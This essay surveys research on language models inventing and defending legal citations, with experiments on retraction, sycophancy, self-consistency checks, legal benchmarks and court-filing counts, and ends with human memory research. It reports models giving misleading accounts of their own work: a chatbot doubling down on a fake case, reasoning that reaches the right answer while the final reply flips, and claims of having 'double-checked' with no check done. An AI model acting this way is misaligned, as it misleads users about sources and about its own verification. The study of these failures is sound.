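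This is strong evidence that the direction controls retraction, but pushing the models along it doesn't make them better at finding their mistakes. On the birthplace questions, about half of the answers that Llama 3.1 8B retracted after the push towards "wrong" were correct.

Fine-tuning made models better at retracting wrong answers. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which "is the correct answer" followed right answers and "is not the correct answer" followed wrong ones. It then retracted 85% of its wrong birthplace answers and 90% of its wrong celebrity answers. On the birthplace questions it also retracted more right answers, and the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%. The original probe separated right from wrong answers better after the training, which seems to have changed the internal signal as well as the wording. But the test questions were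 of the same kind as the training questions, and the model had the relevant facts for all of them, so we can't tell from this result whether such training would help with invented court cases.

### Models that write "wait"

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models because these often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" and revisit answers unnecessarily. Results from other studies are mixed on whether this habit catches false facts.

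In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions about the technical specifications of internet protocols. When the model hallucinated an answer, its reasoning contained an average of 28 hesitations such as "but wait", compared with 13 when the answer was correct. The reasoning behind hallucinated answers was also longer, but hesitations were still about 1.6 times as frequent per token. In that reasoning, the model used 46% of its own false claims, corrected 42% and rejected 13%.

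The data from Lu and colleagues shows that "but wait" in a model's reasoning is no sign that the answer after it is sound. It doesn't establish their conclusion that reflection amplifies hallucinations, because they picked these chains for ending badly, and a hard question could cause both the hesitation and the wrong answer.

Another of their tests more closely resembles a request for a fake opinion. They wrote 863 questions that contained false technical claims, and the model consistently rejected the errors in only 92. In some cases, the model's reasoning identified the error, but the model then made up further facts to support the false claim. When Lu and colleagues edited the reasoning behind hallucinated answers, the model accepted 72% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the hallucination.

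A model can also recover from an error without retracting it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school math problems. The models explicitly corrected the error in under 6% of cases, yet reached the right answer in 55% to 78% with the error left in the text. Qwen3-4B backtracked more often, from 43% of the errors in one set of problems and 82% in another. A model can recover silently in math because it can redo the calculation, but it can't recalculate what a court decided.

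A model may also retain a false claim that it retracted during training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open reasoning models on factual questions and rewarded them only for the final answer. In their example, a model's reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, takes that back and then answers correctly. The reward reinforces the whole text, including the false part. On multiple-choice questions, the models' tendency to pick their own earlier false claims rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for false claims from questions outside the training. Whether the model had retracted the claim made almost no difference, both for the four Qwen models and for the two Olmo models. Multiple-choice questions offer the false claim as an option, so the models might reproduce it less often in ordinary writing.

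### "Are you sure?" in the same conversation

A model that can see its earlier answer is more likely to repeat it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with advice from a fictional second model. In half the conditions, they replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed its answer.

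In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time, so the earlier result wasn't simple copying. Models can drop a visible mistake when the question contains enough information to expose it, but "is *Varghese* a real case?" contains no such information.

Contradiction had the opposite effect, and a stronger one than it should have. If a model has confidence $c$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $r$ picks the other option, its confidence should become

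$$c' = \frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r) + (1-c)r}$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $r = 0.7$, the formula gives 0.79, a drop of 0.11. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contradiction lowered its confidence by an average of 2.6 times the amount the formula gives, which in this example would take it to about 0.63. Agreement changed its confidence by roughly the amount the formula gives. GPT-4o also tended to stick to its first answer when it was visible and to overreact to contradiction.

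"Are you sure?" combines a visible answer with a hint of contradiction but no new information. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let $a$ be the share of first answers that were right, $k$ the share of right answers the model then abandoned, and $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrected. The change in accuracy is

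$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

so the challenge helps only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. The same quantities determine how much a change of answer tells the user. Leaving aside switches from one wrong answer to another, the share of changes that began with a wrong answer is $(1-a)c$ divided by $(1-a)c + ak$. The last column of the table gives that share.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Changes that began with a wrong answer |
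|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 59% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 54% |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 47% |

Room to reason helps a lot. Qwen3-4B corrected more than three times as many wrong answers with long replies as with short ones. Even then, a change of answer was only limited evidence that the first answer had been wrong, raising the probability from 34% before the challenge to 62%.

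Apologies are even less informative. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies on the MMLU questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but usually kept its answer. ChatGPT fit this pattern when it apologized to Schwartz and then claimed more firmly that *Varghese* existed.

Lee's questions listed the right answer among four options, which makes correction easier. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) used questions with short written answers, so the model had to produce the right answer itself. After Qwen2.5-7B had answered 200 trivia questions, the reply "I think that's wrong" led it to abandon 71 right answers and correct only 12 wrong ones. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. The model corrected 65 mistakes when the user's reply contained the right answer, and abandoned 77 right answers when the reply stated a wrong one.

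The answer in the user's message therefore had much more influence than the objection itself. If the same holds for citations, a model may agree with a lawyer who writes "I think you made that case up" whether or not the case is real, because the message supplies an answer as well as an objection. This is an extrapolation, since Tran tested trivia rather than citations.

Tran also allowed the model to abstain. It abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong (about 76), but also on 62% of those it kept getting right (about 71), so abstaining revealed very little. Its answers were more informative, because about 43 of the 48 questions it still answered were ones it had been getting right.

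Reasoning models hold their position better under repeated pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found this for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were also better at challenging false assumptions in a question. But *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that under pressure from the user, such models' written reasoning often still reached the right answer while the final reply switched to a wrong one. A user who sees only the reply would think the model had reconsidered.

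### Asking again in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the earlier claim from the context. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, by Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), showed early on how to use this to detect invented references. They had six models each list 1,000 titles of books and papers in computer science, and counted a title as fake if a web search for the exact words found nothing. By this measure, 47% of GPT-4's titles and 60% of ChatGPT's were fake.

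They then compared two ways of asking the same model about each title. For the direct method, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and scored the title by the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect method, they asked in three independent sessions who wrote it, then had the model estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

The reasoning is that a model can easily say "yes" every time it is asked about a plausible title, but is unlikely to invent the same authors three times. The model said that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but in one session it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as the authors, and in another it named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff.

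For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question separated real from fake titles better than the direct questions did. For GPT-4, the two methods were about equally good, and with either one a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen fake one about 88% of the time. Combining the methods worked best for every model. The smaller Llama 2 models and GPT-3 did much worse.

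The method fails when a fake title strongly suggests a particular author. GPT-4 invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method could fail in the same way for *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. A model might describe the Supreme Court case of that name in several new conversations, and the matching answers would make the fake Eleventh Circuit decision look real.

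Real references can also fail the test if the model has seen the title but can't recall the authors. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a common form of this failure, in which models gave the correct first author of a real paper but invented the others. Similarly, for an obscure court decision, a model might give the correct court and year but a different docket number each time.

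Newer work compares answers from different models rather than repeated answers from one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), references that three or more models gave independently matched real publications 95.6% of the time, nearly six times the rate for a single model. Fabrications vary between models because they aren't based on real publications. The biomedical study likewise found that models rarely repeated fabrications already circulating in the literature. But agreement between closely related models is weaker evidence. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano overlapped far more than most pairs, possibly because they share training.

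Starting a new session does not by itself make a model's review reliable. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and presentation scripts and had a model look for them. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, a review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the first two scores could be chance. Repeating the review can also make the results worse. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a test in which a second round produced 62% more false alarms.

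A different model may be better at judging whether the case is real. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly flagged flawed reasoning by another model 44.1% of the time, but flagged its own only 17.3% of the time.

Whether a new conversation helps depends on where the error comes from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, many of the false claims came from the model's earlier answer, so the model didn't make them when that answer was absent. Tran looked at trivia errors that remained after one request to answer again, and a new chat corrected between 0% and 5% of them across five sets of questions. Those errors probably came from what the model had learned. A made-up page number should be easier to expose, since the model is unlikely to produce the same one twice.

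### When "I double-checked" describes a check

When a model without a search tool writes that it has "double-checked" a case, it hasn't looked the case up anywhere. The sentence is only what a careful assistant might plausibly write after a question about sources.

A model can check some claims as it writes, for example by stating a politician's birthplace and comparing it with the question, as Yang and Jia's models did more often after the push towards "wrong". But it can't check a citation this way unless it memorized which opinion begins on the cited page.

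A model that has a tool for checking claims may not use it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) gave two models such a tool. In 512 first responses, a Qwen model made 33 final claims that it had no support for, while a Gemma model made none. The tasks were artificial, so the rates don't carry over to legal research, but the results suggest that a reply can sound final even when the model has skipped an available check.

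The content of the search results also matters. Tran gave four models one sentence from a document search about each trivia question they persistently got wrong. Sentences that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while the best sentences without it corrected at most 12%. Sentences without the answer also led models to abandon up to 70% of the answers they had been getting right.

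A search for a fake case can only return text about other things, such as real cases with similar names or the real case at the cited page, so the user has to open the result and check whether it is the cited case.

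## Tests on legal questions, from false premises to follow-up questions

Most of the experiments described so far used trivia, arithmetic or invented names. Models show similar failures when tested on the law. ChatGPT models make fewer false citations than they did in 2023, but in a test from October 2026, five of six text-generating models usually picked a legal authority when the right answer was that none applied.

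### Real cases, and rulings that never happened

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested how well four models knew American case law: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts, balanced over time and place, and asked 14 kinds of question about them. The cases were real, but several of the questions resemble Schwartz's requests about *Varghese*:

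| Question about a real case | What counted as right |
|---|---|
| Is it a real case? | Yes |
| Which court decided it? | The exact court, down to the circuit or district |
| What is a quotation from the opinion? | Words close to any passage of the majority opinion |
| Which authority does the opinion cite? | Any case that it cites |
| What is its central holding? | No answer key; two answers that didn't contradict each other |

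Nine of the 14 kinds of question had an answer key. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time on these, and Llama 2 88%. Abstentions didn't count as hallucinations, but the models rarely abstained. They did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed. They did better on newer and more prominent cases. The test used federal decisions picked at random, which few lawyers will ever need, so 58% probably overstates how often GPT-4 hallucinated on everyday legal questions.

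The models scored best when asked whether a case was real. But every case in the main test was real, so a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score. By also asking about fake cases, Dahl and colleagues showed that the models tended to answer yes about any case. ChatGPT's yes to "Is varghese a real case" was therefore normal for models of that time, and it gave Schwartz almost no information about whether the case existed.

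For central holdings and four other complex questions, they asked the model each question twice with the temperature raised, then had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. They treat the share of contradictions as a minimum for the hallucination rate, but strictly it is a minimum for the share of questions with at least one false answer. If a model gives the right holding 90% of the time, two answers will conflict at least 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), although only 10% of answers are wrong. The method also misses errors the model makes twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these stated holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination. If those 300 are typical, the models got most holdings wrong.

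Dahl and colleagues also asked the models about things that never happened. One question was about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge had not dissented. Another asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it has never overruled. The models often gave a plausible answer instead of correcting the false premise.

The paper points out that a model faithful to a prompt containing a false statement will be unfaithful to the facts. The same conflict arises once a fake case is in the conversation, because a reply consistent with the model's earlier answers has to treat the case as real.

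### False premises in 2026

In July 2026, Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models questions with false premises about articles of two data-protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The prompt always allowed the model to answer that no such article existed or that it was unsure.

Some questions asked whether an article covered a subject that it doesn't. The models wrongly said it did in 19.2% of their responses. Other questions assumed that the article existed, for example by asking which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline that appears only in separate regulations. The models named an article for about 30% of these. Jung and Gonen found a similar pattern with invented events.

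How well the models had learned the law mattered more than the form of the question. On ordinary questions about which GDPR article covers a subject, they were right 94% to 100% of the time, and they correctly abstained on 89.3% of the questions that had no answer. On the Saudi law, they were right on only 7% to 40% of ordinary questions and fabricated an article for 48.4% of the unanswerable ones. A model that has nearly memorized a short law can detect that no article fits. No person or language model has memorized all of American case law that well, so models should usually perform on questions about cases much as they did on the Saudi law.

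The false article numbers were also hard to spot. Many were within three of the correct number, and 22 of the wrong citations were to just two articles on common subjects. The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their fabrications. Usage limits on the free services cut the study to 372 of 720 planned responses, including only 52 to the false pairings. The difference between 19% and 30% could therefore be partly due to chance, but the difference between the two laws is too large for chance to explain.

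### Research tools with a legal database

Tools built for lawyers can look up a case before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's context. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but each still did so between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results.

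Retrieval reduces the need to invent a source, but the model can still misapply a real one. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A search might well find the rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. The next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so answering "yes" would be wrong even with a genuine citation. They treat accepting a false premise as a separate failure from citing a source that doesn't exist, because software that checks only whether a source exists won't catch a false premise.

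Courts still find fabricated cases in filings linked to these tools. Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. Its entries for three decisions from April 28 and 29, 2026, list a LexisNexis product or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel as the tool, and a total of 11 fabricated cases. The entries don't establish whether the tool invented the cases or the lawyer got them elsewhere.

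### When the right authority is missing

Even a perfect search finds nothing if no court has accepted the argument, as seems to have been true in *Mata*. Demir tested what models do in a simpler version of this situation, using 5,314 multiple-choice questions from the CaseHOLD dataset. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement of what the cited court held. Each question gives an excerpt from an opinion with that statement removed, and the model must pick the missing holding from five real ones. Demir added a sixth option, that none of them was right. In 1,670 questions he also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

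In one excerpt, a court declines to create a remedy that looks better in hindsight, then cites *In re Bernal*. When the real holding was replaced with another about remedies, all six generative models picked the replacement.

The test also included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives results for two of them and for all six generative models.

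| Model | Right on the original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
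| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |

Accuracy doesn't reliably predict how a model behaves when the right answer is missing. When no holding was right, pplx-decider picked a wrong one far more often than Gemini, though the two are tied on the original questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 also picked more wrong holdings than Mistral Small, despite being more accurate.

A low rate of wrong picks isn't enough either. Jev had the lowest rate among the ten models, partly because it abstained on a quarter of the answerable questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked a wrong holding only 21.8% of the time, but it abstained on 58.1% of the answerable questions. Demir then trained it on correct answers, which made it much better overall. Unnecessary abstentions fell to 7.2%, but wrong picks rose to 38.1% as the model became more likely to pick a holding when none fit.

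When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer would probably accept the extra reviews, since a lookup takes minutes and a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

This test is hard to compare in difficulty with a real conversation. The question offers "none of these" as an answer, which makes it easier than Schwartz's prompts, which never did. But the substitutes resemble the missing holding, and the models could reply only with the letter of an option, which makes the test harder. The generative models were mostly cheap and on their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. The models also chose among real holdings instead of writing their own. In another study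 that Demir cites, though, models had to write legal arguments, and most did so even when told to stop if there was no factual basis.

### False citations per document

In Liu and colleagues' drafting test, the models chose which cases to cite. GPT-5.1 produced more false citations than the best GPT-4o release, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The eight models tested were the defaults for free ChatGPT users at the time, so they are probably close to what many people without a lawyer used.

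The obscurity of the cited cases doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than earlier models. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations per case. The GPT-4o models cited the most varied and least famous cases, with a median as low as 105, but one of them had the lowest error rate of any model.

A rate of 6.57% sounds low, but a brief contains many citations. The eight models wrote 736 documents with more than 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. If a fraction $h$ of citations is false and each is independent of the others, the chance that a document with $n$ citations contains at least one false one is

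$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

For $n = 11$, this is 13% at GPT-4o's best rate of 1.23% and 53% at GPT-5.1's rate. False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. But newer models write more citations per document than older ones, which raises the chance for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues also counted only fake cases and mismatched names, so a real case cited for a point it doesn't support would add to the total.

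They then tested whether AI could catch such errors, using 1,300 excerpts from briefs and model-written holdings. Of the 4,499 citations in these excerpts, 1,107 were false. GPT-5, with tools to search legal databases, found 84.4% of the false ones (its recall, $R$). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of its alarms that were correct (precision, $P$), was 55.0%. Since $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, its precision was about 41%, so roughly six in ten alarms were counted as false. Some of those may have been justified, because the system also found several mistakes in briefs that lawyers had written before language models were in use. It was worst at detecting wrong page references within real cases, finding only 52.8% of them.

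### The count of court matters

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. The first figure below comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the latest comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Matters in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,398 |
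| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

For an entry, a court must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. An accusation alone is normally not enough. In 933 of the 2,203 matters in October, a party had cited a real authority for a proposition that the authority doesn't support.

The quarterly numbers are falling, and they are more informative than the total, which can only go up. According to Robert, Charlotin logged 462 matters in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues reported that filings with fabricated citations were growing steadily.

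Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in recording. In December 2025 the database had 712 matters. By October 2026 it had 939 from before 2026 (2,203 minus the 1,264 from 2026), so at least 227 older matters had been missing. The counts for the most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way. The fourth-quarter figure also covers only 54 days, and the same pace over a full quarter would give about 200. That would still be well below the third quarter's 376, so the decline may be real, but its size won't be clear for some months.

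None of these numbers measures how often models hallucinate, because they also depend on how many people use AI to write filings, how many check the result, and how often a judge or opponent notices. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database is of little use for studying elaboration, since its entries rarely include what the user typed.

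### Two follow-up questions

Schwartz got most of his material by asking follow-up questions, and *HalluHard* is the legal test described here that comes closest to this. Its legal part has 250 opening questions. Two hundred come from the questions that Magesh and Surani used, and a model wrote the other 50 based on old California bar exams. In one question, a man is on trial for assault, and his witness wants to testify that the defendant talked the night before the crime about leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether this testimony is admissible.

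The model must support every legal claim with a precise citation, including the page. A second model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers. Software extracts claims with their citations and selects up to five per answer. For each claim, a judge model searches the web for the cited source, reads it and decides whether it exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. To save money, the researchers ran only 100 of the 250 conversations, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model.

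The table gives the share of claims that failed either check, for legal questions and for questions about scientific research.

| Model | Legal | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% | 92.9% |
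| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% |

A claim failed if the citation had the wrong year or page, or if the source supported only part of the claim, so these are not rates of fake cases. The instructions also required exact pages, the kind of arbitrary fact that models remember worst. This probably explains much of why the rates are so much higher than the 6.57% in Liu and colleagues' test. The judge model's decisions matched those of human checkers 97.0% of the time on whether a source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. That comparison used about 120 claims on research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law is less certain.

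### Reasoning and web search

Within each family, the larger and newer models did better. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but more reasoning didn't always help more. Its error rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did about as well as its ordinary one. The researchers note that models write longer answers with more sources when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.2 gave 647 distinct references with no reasoning and 920 at high effort.

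Web search lowered the legal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2-thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. With at most 1,500 claims per model, a two-point difference could easily be chance, so search probably made little difference to GPT-5.2-thinking.

On research questions, search helped both models much more. It especially reduced citations to sources that didn't exist as cited, from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of that model's claims that went beyond what the source supported fell from 73.8% to 51.6%, which is still more than half. Search may help less in law because many opinions are hard to access without a subscription. Liu and colleagues found that limited access to legal data hindered even their best checking system.

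### Why the error rate rises over a conversation

In the legal conversations, the share of false claims rose from one answer to the next, as it did for research and medical questions. The researchers attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first answer came back later when seven models answered research questions. The share of these references that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2.

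So even for GPT-5.2, more than three quarters of the wrong references did not reappear, and most of the later errors were probably new. This count could miss some elaboration, because a model can add false details about a source without repeating the reference. It could also overstate the conversation's influence, because a model might give the same wrong reference in a new conversation.

Coding questions showed the opposite trend. The researchers explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. They also scored each coding reply as a whole, so a shorter reply had fewer chances to fail.

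This explanation weakens their account of the legal results, because if easier follow-ups can lower the error rate in coding, harder ones can raise it in law. The second model was told to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. A third question about a narrow line of precedent may be harder than the bar exam question that began the conversation, regardless of the answers in between. Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the first two answers and then asking the same third question.

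### Better models, and errors that cluster more

*HalluHard*'s finding that more capable models hallucinate less may seem to conflict with Chakrabarti's, that errors compound more strongly in larger ones. But the first is about how often a model is wrong, and the second is about how much one error raises the chance of another. Let $a$ be the chance of a false claim after a true one and $p$ the chance after a false one. Over a long text, the share of false claims settles at

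$$\frac{a}{a + 1 - p}$$

Chakrabarti's figures for Qwen3-8B, 0.29 and 0.50, give an overall error rate of 37%. Those for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.74 and 0.80, give 79%. Errors cluster more in the larger model, but it is still wrong less than half as often as the smaller one. Even if snowballing caused all the clustering, it would raise the larger model's error rate by only about 8 points, from 29% to 37%.

GPT-5.2 fits this pattern. In the count of repeated references, it gave 166 wrong ones in its first answers, compared with 299 for GPT-5, but it repeated 34 of them (about 20%), while GPT-5 repeated only 16 (about 5%). Claude Opus 4.5 repeated under 4%, though, so more capable models don't always repeat more of their errors. A lawyer who finds one fake case in a good model's answer should trust the rest of it less than the model's average error rate would suggest.

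### What the follow-up questions leave out

*HalluHard*'s follow-up questions continue a legal topic, but they return to a fake case only if the second model happens to generate a question about one. The published rates don't separate those exchanges from the rest. Dahl and colleagues asked about cases they knew to be fake, but only whether the cases existed. Demir's models answered one multiple-choice question at a time.

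These results therefore don't show how often a model that has cited a fake case will write an opinion for it on request. The rise over turns would look the same whether a model retracted every fake case as soon as the user asked about it and then made new mistakes on each new question, or defended each fake case and kept adding to it, as ChatGPT did with *Varghese*. *HalluHard* tested models released between August and December 2025. The newer models in Demir's test could only pick an option, so they had no chance to elaborate.

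## Witnesses pressed for details they never saw

People can usually tell which parts of an event they remember. If they are free to stay silent or give a rough answer, most of what they report is correct. If pressed to answer a question about something that never happened, they tend to object first and then make something up. Some later remember the invention as part of the event.

### Recall as reconstruction

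In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to study a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts," and write it out from memory, in some cases several times over months or years. They shortened it and replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones. Canoes became boats, for example, and a seal hunt became a fishing trip. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story from the parts they have kept and from what they expect such a story to contain, rather than replaying a stored copy.

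How freely people rebuild a memory depends on what they think the listener wants. In *Some Experiments Relating to Bartlett's Theory of Remembering* (Gauld and Stephenson, 1967), participants made fewer errors when the instructions stressed accuracy. Some of Bartlett's readers therefore probably knew they were filling gaps, and did so because they had been asked for a story and a story needs connections. A witness can also fill a gap knowingly, and may later forget that the detail was filler.

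### Saying "don't know" without searching

A person asked a question first has to decide whether to search their memory at all. Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish (2008), in *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering*, list this decision among the steps before retrieval and treat checking what comes to mind as a separate set of steps afterwards.

The early decision can be very fast. Most people asked whether a stranger's neighbor owns a piano will say "I don't know" at once. Asked whether an old friend owns one, they may stop to think about the friend's living room. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) explained the difference with two stages in *Decisions About Ignorance*. People first do a quick search of memory for anything relevant, and if they find nothing, they answer "don't know" immediately. If they find something, they have to check whether it settles the question, which takes longer.

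Their most telling result came from sentences that participants had just learned, some of which stated that a fact was unknown, such as whether a certain man owned a certain object. Participants were slower to answer "don't know" about these facts than about things the sentences had never mentioned. The two-stage account predicts this delay, because the first search finds the sentence about the unknown fact and the person then has to recall its content before answering. The delay would be odd if "don't know" simply meant that memory was empty. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories in six experiments.

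People also reason from the absence of a memory. One man, asked whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, was certain he hadn't, because it was "not something that one would forget". A witness asked about a fight or an injury that never took place can rule it out the same way. This reasoning doesn't work for the color of a bag, which a witness could easily have seen and forgotten.

Giving up early also saves effort. Ackerman notes in *It's Time to Opt Out* (2026) that people generally spend the most time on the items they are least likely to get right, and that they can avoid some of this waste by quickly giving up on the very hard ones.

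### The feeling of knowing

People sometimes feel sure they know an answer they can't recall. In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) asked people to predict whether they would recognize answers they had failed to recall, then tested whether they did. Their predictions were fairly accurate. The two experiments had only 22 and 16 participants, but the feeling of knowing has since become a standard subject of memory research.

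According to Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, the feeling of knowing reflects how much partial information comes to mind, such as a first letter or a related name, rather than a direct reading of what memory contains. The feeling is only as reliable as that information. Someone asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" may think of Beethoven and Mozart and feel close to the answer, which is Schubert.

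A question can also make people feel that they know the answer. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) cites experiments in which seeing part of a question beforehand strengthened this feeling, even when it didn't help people recall the answer.

### Withholding an answer

Once an answer has come to mind, the person has to decide whether to give it. Koriat and Goldsmith describe this as two steps. The person first estimates the probability $P_a$ that the answer is right, then gives the answer if that estimate reaches a threshold:

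$$P_a \geq P_{rc}$$

The threshold $P_{rc}$ depends on the stakes. The break-even point is 0.50 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and 0.91 when the penalty is ten times the reward.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. In the first round they had to answer everything, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second round they took the same test but could skip questions. One group earned a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, while the other lost ten shekels for each wrong one.

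| | Had to answer | Could skip, equal penalty | Could skip, tenfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers: share of given answers that were right | 46.7% | 76.4% | 88.1% |
| Written answers: share of all questions answered correctly | 46.7% | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| Multiple choice: share of given answers that were right | 63.5% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Multiple choice: share of all questions answered correctly | 63.5% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

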